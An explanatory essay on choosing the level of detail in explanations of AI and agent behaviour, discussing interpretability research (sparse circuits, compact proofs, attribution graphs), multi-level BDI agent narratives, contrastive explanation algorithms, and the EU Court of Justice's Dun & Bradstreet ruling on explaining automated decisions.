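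Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against capability, which they measured by how well the network predicts code. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. The researchers have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

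Small circuits still took a lot of work to understand. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. They acknowledge that the number of connections in a circuit is only a proxy for how well people understand it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many single weights in weight-sparse networks have a meaning of their own, which is not the case in ordinary networks. People might then be able to understand a connection without first tracing a whole circuit, but a larger network would still have a great many connections.

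### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the trade-off for a network that stays the same. They turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

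The networks have a single layer and pick the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The most direct proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. If someone explains that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, a proof can instead check that the network attends more to larger numbers than to smaller ones, which involves only 4,096 pairs, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

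The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because the explanation leaves out many small things the network does, and the proof has to assume that all of them push towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that the small, patternless errors from these omissions add up, and they regard this as a key obstacle to short proofs. One remedy they suggest is to consider the typical case instead of the worst case, which would make the result less of a guarantee.

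*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can assess explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. Unusually, nobody has to judge whether an explanation is "satisfying". But the method measures a proof's length by the work a computer does to check it, so people may find a short proof hard to read. Gross and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and report that the proofs gave them no new insights into their networks.

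### Starting from fine detail or from a practical question

A coarse explanation can be plausible but false. If someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's graphs instead show that one path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the network combines the two results. Someone who started from the school method and looked only for a carried digit would have missed this.

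Lindsey and colleagues prefer to begin with as few assumptions as possible. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. They doubt that they would have guessed the details of many of their findings, and expect guessing to become harder as models improve. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from large, partly understood units may reflect the choice of units as well as the network.

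The main argument for letting a practical question set the level of detail is that a fuller explanation takes more resources. Gao and colleagues consider the resources needed to understand a leading model across everything it was trained on prohibitive. They suggest "seeking to understand less" by studying a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. A simpler tool may also be enough to test a hypothesis once researchers have one. Lindsey and colleagues agree, and call such methods complementary to theirs, but reply that finding the hypothesis is often the hardest part.

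Fine-grained methods also simplify. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the network completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". A graph built with a separate dictionary of features for each layer shows a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. A cross-layer dictionary merges the repeated features, which makes the graph easier to read but removes the chain. If the original network works through such a chain, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

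Even a great deal of effort may not produce a readable account. Gao and colleagues suggest that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important calculations in a safety audit, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that there is none.

Fine detail seems most valuable while researchers are still looking for a hypothesis, or when they suspect that the accepted story is wrong. Once they have a coarse claim, they can often test it directly, as they did by swapping Texas for California. A list of every Texas feature would then add little for most purposes. Such a test isn't conclusive, since a swap can succeed for the wrong reason, as seems to have happened with the two-digit sums in *Parasite Features*. A coarse claim is safer if it also predicts what happens in new cases.

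### From single answers to whole behaviours

An attribution graph explains one token, whereas a behaviour model covers many runs. If each of the 13 commands in the invented date-repair example had about 20 tokens, explaining all 260 at one to two hours each would take between six and thirteen weeks of full-time work. Even that estimate assumes prompts of tens of words, while a coding agent rereads thousands. A developer would therefore have to pick a decision worth explaining, which a behaviour model can help with.

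Combining many graphs into one general model is also difficult. Because features split, the same idea can appear as different features in different prompts, as with "during". Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections between features across all prompts at once, but many of the strongest connections linked features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect. The map became readable when they limited it to addition problems. Limiting a behaviour model to one kind of task may also make it easier to read.

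The practice of merging items for a particular purpose transfers to modelling a coding agent. Treating three "digital" features as one because only the letter D matters is the same kind of decision as treating two commands as one state because the agent does the same thing after both. The figures don't transfer, so a completeness score of 0.70 with 55 nodes is no reason to think that 55 states would suit a model of a coding agent.

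Researchers can also use circuits to answer questions that recorded actions can't, such as whether the traffic-light agent responds to the green light or to the lamp that comes on with it. They could test this by changing the agent's internal activity for the light and the lamp separately or, with less work, by switching on the lamp alone.

In one case, a circuit revealed a fault that ordinary use might not have. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse networks determines whether to close a nested list with two brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the signal. The network failed on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A behaviour model built from traces with only short lists would not have predicted this failure.

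## Different levels of detail for developers and end users in practice

People who design explanation tools often advise giving developers a detailed explanation and end users a coarser one. The two groups usually do different work, but someone still has to decide what each explanation should include, and a person's role is only a rough guide to what they know.

### One refusal told at three levels

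*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) covers agents named after their beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent's program keeps explicit records of the current situation (beliefs), what the agent should achieve (desires, or goals once it commits to them) and which plans it is carrying out (intentions). A log can therefore include the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

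The framework turns one log into three narratives. The implementation level is for developers and follows the workings of Jason, the agents' programming language. The design level is for software designers and covers only beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The domain level is for end users and describes events in the terms used in the system's requirements.

Fixed rules connect the levels. If the log records that the agent selected a plan and then created an intention, these steps become a single event at the design level, "new intention". Other rules link events within a level, so that an intention explains an action and a goal explains the intention. These links have to agree across levels, so if a goal explains an intention at the design level, the log entries behind the goal must also explain the entries behind the intention.

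The running example is a household robot that brings its owner beer from the fridge, up to a daily limit. The table shows what happens when the owner asks for more than the limit.

| Level | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Domain | The robot received a request for a beer, found that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused. |
| Design | The robot adopted the goal that the owner has a beer. No plan for this goal was applicable, so the robot formed an intention to handle the failure with the plan "too_much_beer", and told the owner. |
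| Implementation | Reasoning cycle 11 started and a message arrived. The program created a goal, listed the plan options, selected one and created intention 59. It put together the text of an apology, sent it, and removed the intention and the goal. |

The full implementation narrative has 12 entries, and the last one states that the program removed the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner got no beer. In Jason, a goal presumably counts as achieved once the backup plan finishes. A Jason programmer would know this, but an end user would think the entry was false. The developers' version could therefore misinform end users as well as take them longer to read.

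### Faults that the levels reveal or hide

Yan and colleagues planted two faults in the robot's program to show how the implementation level helps developers. In one, the programmer forgot the command to open the fridge. The narrative shows that taking the beer failed and that the robot then gave up the goal. The ordinary printed console output also contains the name of the action and the words "action_failed", in a dense block of code, although the paper says it doesn't specifically mention the reason. The narrative therefore made the information easier to find but didn't add to it. Neither version mentions the closed fridge door, because the tool records the agent and not its surroundings.

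In the other case, the programmer forgot to update the robot's beliefs after a delivery from the supermarket, so the robot ordered more beer instead of serving it. The implementation narrative shows that the robot chose a plan whose condition is that the fridge has no beer, which points to the missing update. The design level gives the name of a chosen plan but not its condition, so it would have been less useful.

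The example contains a third fault, which Yan and colleagues don't mention. The robot tells its owner that it may not hand out more than 10 beers a day, but the printed program refuses only when the number already consumed is greater than 10, so the robot brings an eleventh. None of the three accounts of the refusal reveals this. Even the most detailed one names the condition "too_much" without showing how the program calculates it. A reader could find the fault by counting the deliveries in a domain-level narrative of the whole day, so here a coarse account of the day is more useful than a detailed account of one refusal.

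The framework's formal rules allow such omissions. They protect soundness by requiring every event in a higher narrative to rest on at least one event in the level below. They do much less to protect completeness, because no rule requires every important lower-level event to appear in the higher narrative.

The prototype covers only the implementation and design levels. For the domain level, someone who knows the application would have to list the relevant events, the links between them and the patterns that produce them. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a conference summary with the same title, still leave that level for future work. They had not yet tested the tool with users when they published the full paper, so it provides no evidence that end users would understand the domain level better.

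They also suggest extending the framework to agents based on language models. This would be harder because such an agent usually keeps no explicit list of intentions that a program could log. A builder would have to infer intentions from behaviour, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did with the cooks in Overcooked.

### Letting the question set the level

The prototype can't answer questions about why an agent did *not* do something. Such questions are natural for end users, who may notice only that the robot didn't do what they expected. A user who asks one also reveals what they expected the robot to do.

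*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) illustrates these different levels of detail with a robot that puts away groceries but needs a person's help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A lay user who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself is told that it can't reach. An expert who proposes a particular grip is told that gripping the jar near the bottom would make the arm hit the table.

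Their algorithm chooses the detail from the question, without knowing the reader's level in advance. It needs a planning model, which lists the relevant facts about the world and, for each action, the conditions it requires and the effects it has. The algorithm treats the reader's picture of the task as the same model with some facts missing. It then works as follows:

1. List the facts that the reader may not know about.
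2. Arrange the possible pictures from coarse to fine, so that each step down adds one fact.
3. Take the alternative plan that the reader expected, known as a foil, and keep only the pictures in which it would work.
4. Starting from the coarsest of these, find the cheapest set of facts that makes the foil fail.

In the main example, a rover on Mars returns to its base to recharge before it collects a rock, and an operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The answer can be just that the rover needs a battery level above 75% to take a sample, without describing the other battery thresholds or the storage system.

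The same method would work for the coding agent that fixed the date bug. Its plan was to edit, run the tests, run the script and finish. Suppose there are three facts the user may not know. The burden of each fact is the number of separate changes it makes to the user's understanding of the task.

| Fact | Cost | Rules out "edit, then finish"? | Rules out "edit, run the tests, then finish"? |
|---|---|---|---|
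| The project accepts a change only after its tests pass | 1 | Yes | No |
| The agent must try out the reported date, which the tests don't cover | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The tests need a network connection | 2 | No | No |

A user who asks why the agent didn't finish right after the edit needs only the first fact. A user who asks why it didn't finish after the tests evidently already expects testing, and needs the second. Neither user needs to know about the network.

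If a user asks both questions, the second fact alone is the cheapest answer, at a cost of 3. Finding the cheapest answer can take very long when there are many facts and foils, so Sreedharan and colleagues also offer a faster, greedy method. At each step, it adds the fact with the lowest cost per foil that it rules out. Here it would start with the first fact (1 per foil, against 1.5 for the second) and then have to add the second anyway, for a total of 4. When one fact can rule out at most k foils, the standard guarantee is that the greedy answer costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum. (The paper gives the factor as ln k, which can't be right, because it would be zero when k is 1.)

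The algorithm estimates the reader's level less well than its description suggests. A plan that works in a detailed picture also works in every coarser one, since removing facts only removes obstacles. The user's question therefore never rules out the coarsest picture, and the algorithm plans its answer for the least informed person who could have asked. An answer that is enough for that person is enough for everyone else, but an expert and a beginner who ask the same question get the same answer unless the builder has excluded some pictures beforehand. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021), a longer version of the work, acknowledges that the explanations may include much that the user already knows.

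### How much the algorithm can leave out

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method by computer on 30 versions of each of five standard planning problems. In each version, they randomly chose half of the kinds of facts to treat as possibly unknown to the reader. The table compares the effort needed to explain all of these with the effort needed for the least demanding sufficient answer.

| Problem | Explaining everything, one foil | Cheapest answer, one foil | Explaining everything, four foils | Cheapest answer, four foils |
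|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartending | 84.1 | 6.9 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Mars rover | 168.7 | 3.6 | 192.8 | 10.9 |
| Satellites | 53.0 | 18.7 | 62.7 | 43.3 |
| Woodworking | 156.7 | 14.5 | 154.0 | 28.6 |
| Pushing boxes | 220.6 | 51.2 | 220.7 | 136.4 |

The smallest answer needed 2% to 35% of the changes required to explain everything when there was one foil, and 6% to 69% when there were four. The savings shrink as readers ask more questions, so a reader with many questions about the satellites might as well get the full account. With four foils, the greedy method's answers needed 1% to 7% more changes than the smallest ones. On the rover problems, it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204 for an exhaustive search.

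These costs measure changes to a model rather than reading time. Sreedharan and colleagues note that understanding may also depend on the reader's mental load and familiarity with the concepts, which they left out to keep the problem simple. The method also needs an exact list of conditions for every action. Behaviour models recovered from traces lack this list because they record what an agent did, not what would have stopped it from doing something else.

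### Whether shorter answers help people

In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 28 students to play a game in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. Nobody told the students the rules. Whenever they attempted an impossible move, half of them saw a full description of the game's state and rules, and half saw a version reduced to the facts behind their mistakes. The students with the short version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, while the others took 200.9 seconds. They also rated their workload lower on a questionnaire (8.4 against 10.1).

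This supports leaving out facts that don't bear on the mistake, though each group had only 14 people. It doesn't test the search for the optimal answer, because the researchers switched that search off and picked one of the conditions that had failed.

*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025) reports a later, larger experiment by the same three researchers, which compared several ways to simplify an explanation. They recruited 180 people, 30 for each of six versions. The explanation answered a traveller who asked why a trip couldn't take only an hour. The shortest version combined four simplifications. It left out most of the facts, treated uncertain events as certain, removed actions that didn't contribute to the goal, and explained only how to reach the airport terminal, not how to board the plane. It had 1,493 characters, compared with 4,596 in the full version.

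The researchers then asked how the traveller could speed up the trip. They excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions. Among those who answered correctly, people with the shortest version took 238 seconds on average, and people with the full version took 394 seconds (p = 0.0004).

The shortest version seems to have saved people a lot of time, but it didn't clearly make them more accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues report a "drastic reduction" in correct answers with the full version, from 22 to 18. But after exclusions, 22 of 27 people (81%) were right with the shortest version, compared with 18 of 21 (86%) with the full one. Counting everyone recruited, the figures are 73% and 60%. The exclusions matter because the length of the full version may itself have caused people to run out of time.

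Character count was a poor guide to how long people took. When the researchers put back the unnecessary actions, the text had 2,274 characters and people took 370 seconds. When they put back the unnecessary facts instead, people took 300 seconds, even though the text was longer, at 3,211 characters. The averages are uncertain enough that the order could be due to chance, but the longer text showed no sign of being slower. A designer who cuts an explanation for end users should perhaps remove irrelevant actions first, even if removing other material would shorten the text more.

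### Starting short and adding detail on request

A designer can also let users move between levels of detail instead of assigning them one. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) proposes that a robot first give a quick, high-level reason for an action, then more detail if the user asks. The paper points out that a fixed division into novices and experts fails people who want both levels at once or want to switch. The prototype by Yan and colleagues also lets any user open either of the two finished levels.

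Layered disclosure saves time if most readers can stop early. Suppose 100 people use an explanation with a one-minute summary and a ten-minute full version, and 20 of them need the full version. If all 100 read the full version, they spend 1,000 minutes in total. If everyone reads the summary and only those 20 continue, they spend 300.

But people don't always know that they need more. The owner of the beer robot would have no reason to ask for more detail, since the summary of the refusal seems to explain everything. Suppose five of the 20 stop at the summary. The total falls to 250 minutes, so layering saves 750 minutes but leaves five people without something they needed. This is worthwhile only if each of these five failures does less harm than 150 minutes of lost time. That is probably true for a music recommender, but not for an agent that can delete a company's files.

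The system could instead decide when to offer an explanation. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a list of the actions a particular user would expect next, and explains itself when its action isn't on the list. If it drives to the dishwasher unexpectedly, it gives the belief that prompted this (the door is closed) and the intention (to open it). This spares people explanations of the obvious. But it wouldn't help with a mistake that looks normal, such as when an agent runs tests as expected but chooses the wrong ones. Some warnings should therefore appear in the top layer even if no one is surprised or asks.

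### What European law counts as an explanation

European law limits an organisation's choice of how much detail to give about some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The European Union's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025.

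A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy, using an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached its prediction. The information also seemed to be wrong, since it suggested that she had very good credit.

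The court in Vienna that had to enforce this decision appointed an expert, who went to the other extreme and wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this.

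The Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, and a formula they can't follow doesn't help them do that. The Court also held that a complicated procedure doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

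The Court suggested, as one option, telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. The agency might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If its record of her move was wrong, she would know what to challenge. Like Sreedharan and colleagues' algorithm, this explanation compares the actual result with the one the person expected and leaves out details that make no difference.

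Such a comparison could also hide a reason to object. The expert listed sex among the kinds of data the agency might have used, and a customer who heard only about her address might never learn whether her sex had counted too. But the judgment also requires the explanation to make clear which of her personal data the agency used. A short list of the data and one or two comparisons would cover both points and could still fit on a page.

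The Court's requirement that an explanation describe the procedure "actually applied" matters as much as its demand for brevity. A simple explanation isn't enough if it doesn't match that procedure. If the agency produced two conflicting assessments, it has to explain the difference between them. The Court therefore expects an explanation to be sound, but not to include every step.

The ruling also provides for a second, expert audience. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

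The judgment concerns personal data and decisions with serious effects on someone, so it doesn't set a general standard for explaining AI and wouldn't normally cover a coding agent that repairs a program. It also leaves national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is clear enough. The Court adds in its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that people must be able to understand *how* a company used their data, as well as which data it used. Only the judgment is binding, but its reference to "procedure and principles" supports this reading.

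### People with the same role can need different things

The terms "developer" and "end user" combine at least three things: what people know, what they want to do and how much time they have. A programmer who has just joined a project may know less about its agent than an office worker who has used it every day for a year. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* gives the example of a robot driving to a kitchen. An end user who told it to clean the kitchen needs no explanation, but an end user who sees it drive there and doesn't know why does need one.

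A person's role is still a useful starting point because it is often available to the system before anyone asks a question. The system can start by showing developers implementation details and everyone else a summary, then adjust to what people ask. Making the starting point permanent causes harm, because an end user who can't get past the summary can't investigate a suspicious result, and a developer who sees only single events may miss a pattern over a whole day.

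Separate levels can also lead two readers to believe different things about the same event. In the beer example, the implementation narrative ends with an achieved goal, while the domain narrative ends with a refusal. If a customer complains about the refusal, a support worker who looks at the wrong line of the log might reply that the request succeeded. The rules that connect the levels already record which log entries each sentence of a higher narrative is based on. A tool could use these rules to let readers select a sentence and see its log entries, which would at least show both people that they were discussing the same event.

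### Reliability instead of explanation

Test results may be more useful to end users than any description of how a system works. Suppose a shop owner lets an agent maintain her website, and tests show that it repairs spelling errors correctly 99% of the time and payment errors 80% of the time. She can then have a programmer check only the payment repairs. A graph of how the agent searches, edits and tests would take longer to read and wouldn't give her these numbers. Similarly, in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a short warning about an unusual apartment helped people more than seeing the formula did.

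This is a good argument for people who only have to decide when to rely on a system, provided that there are enough tests and they resemble the work the agent will do. An agent that made no mistakes in 20 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the tests included only shops with one currency, the 80% figure may not hold for a shop with three, and a short account of how the agent handles prices could warn the owner.

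The argument is much weaker for people who are affected by a decision but don't use the system. The Austrian customer had no choice about whether to rely on the credit score. Even if the agency's scores were right 99 times out of 100, she would need the reasons for her own score to find out whether it was the exception. Calling both her and the shop owner "end users" hides the fact that he or she needs to know how often the agent fails at each kind of repair, while the customer needs to know which facts about her led to the refusal.
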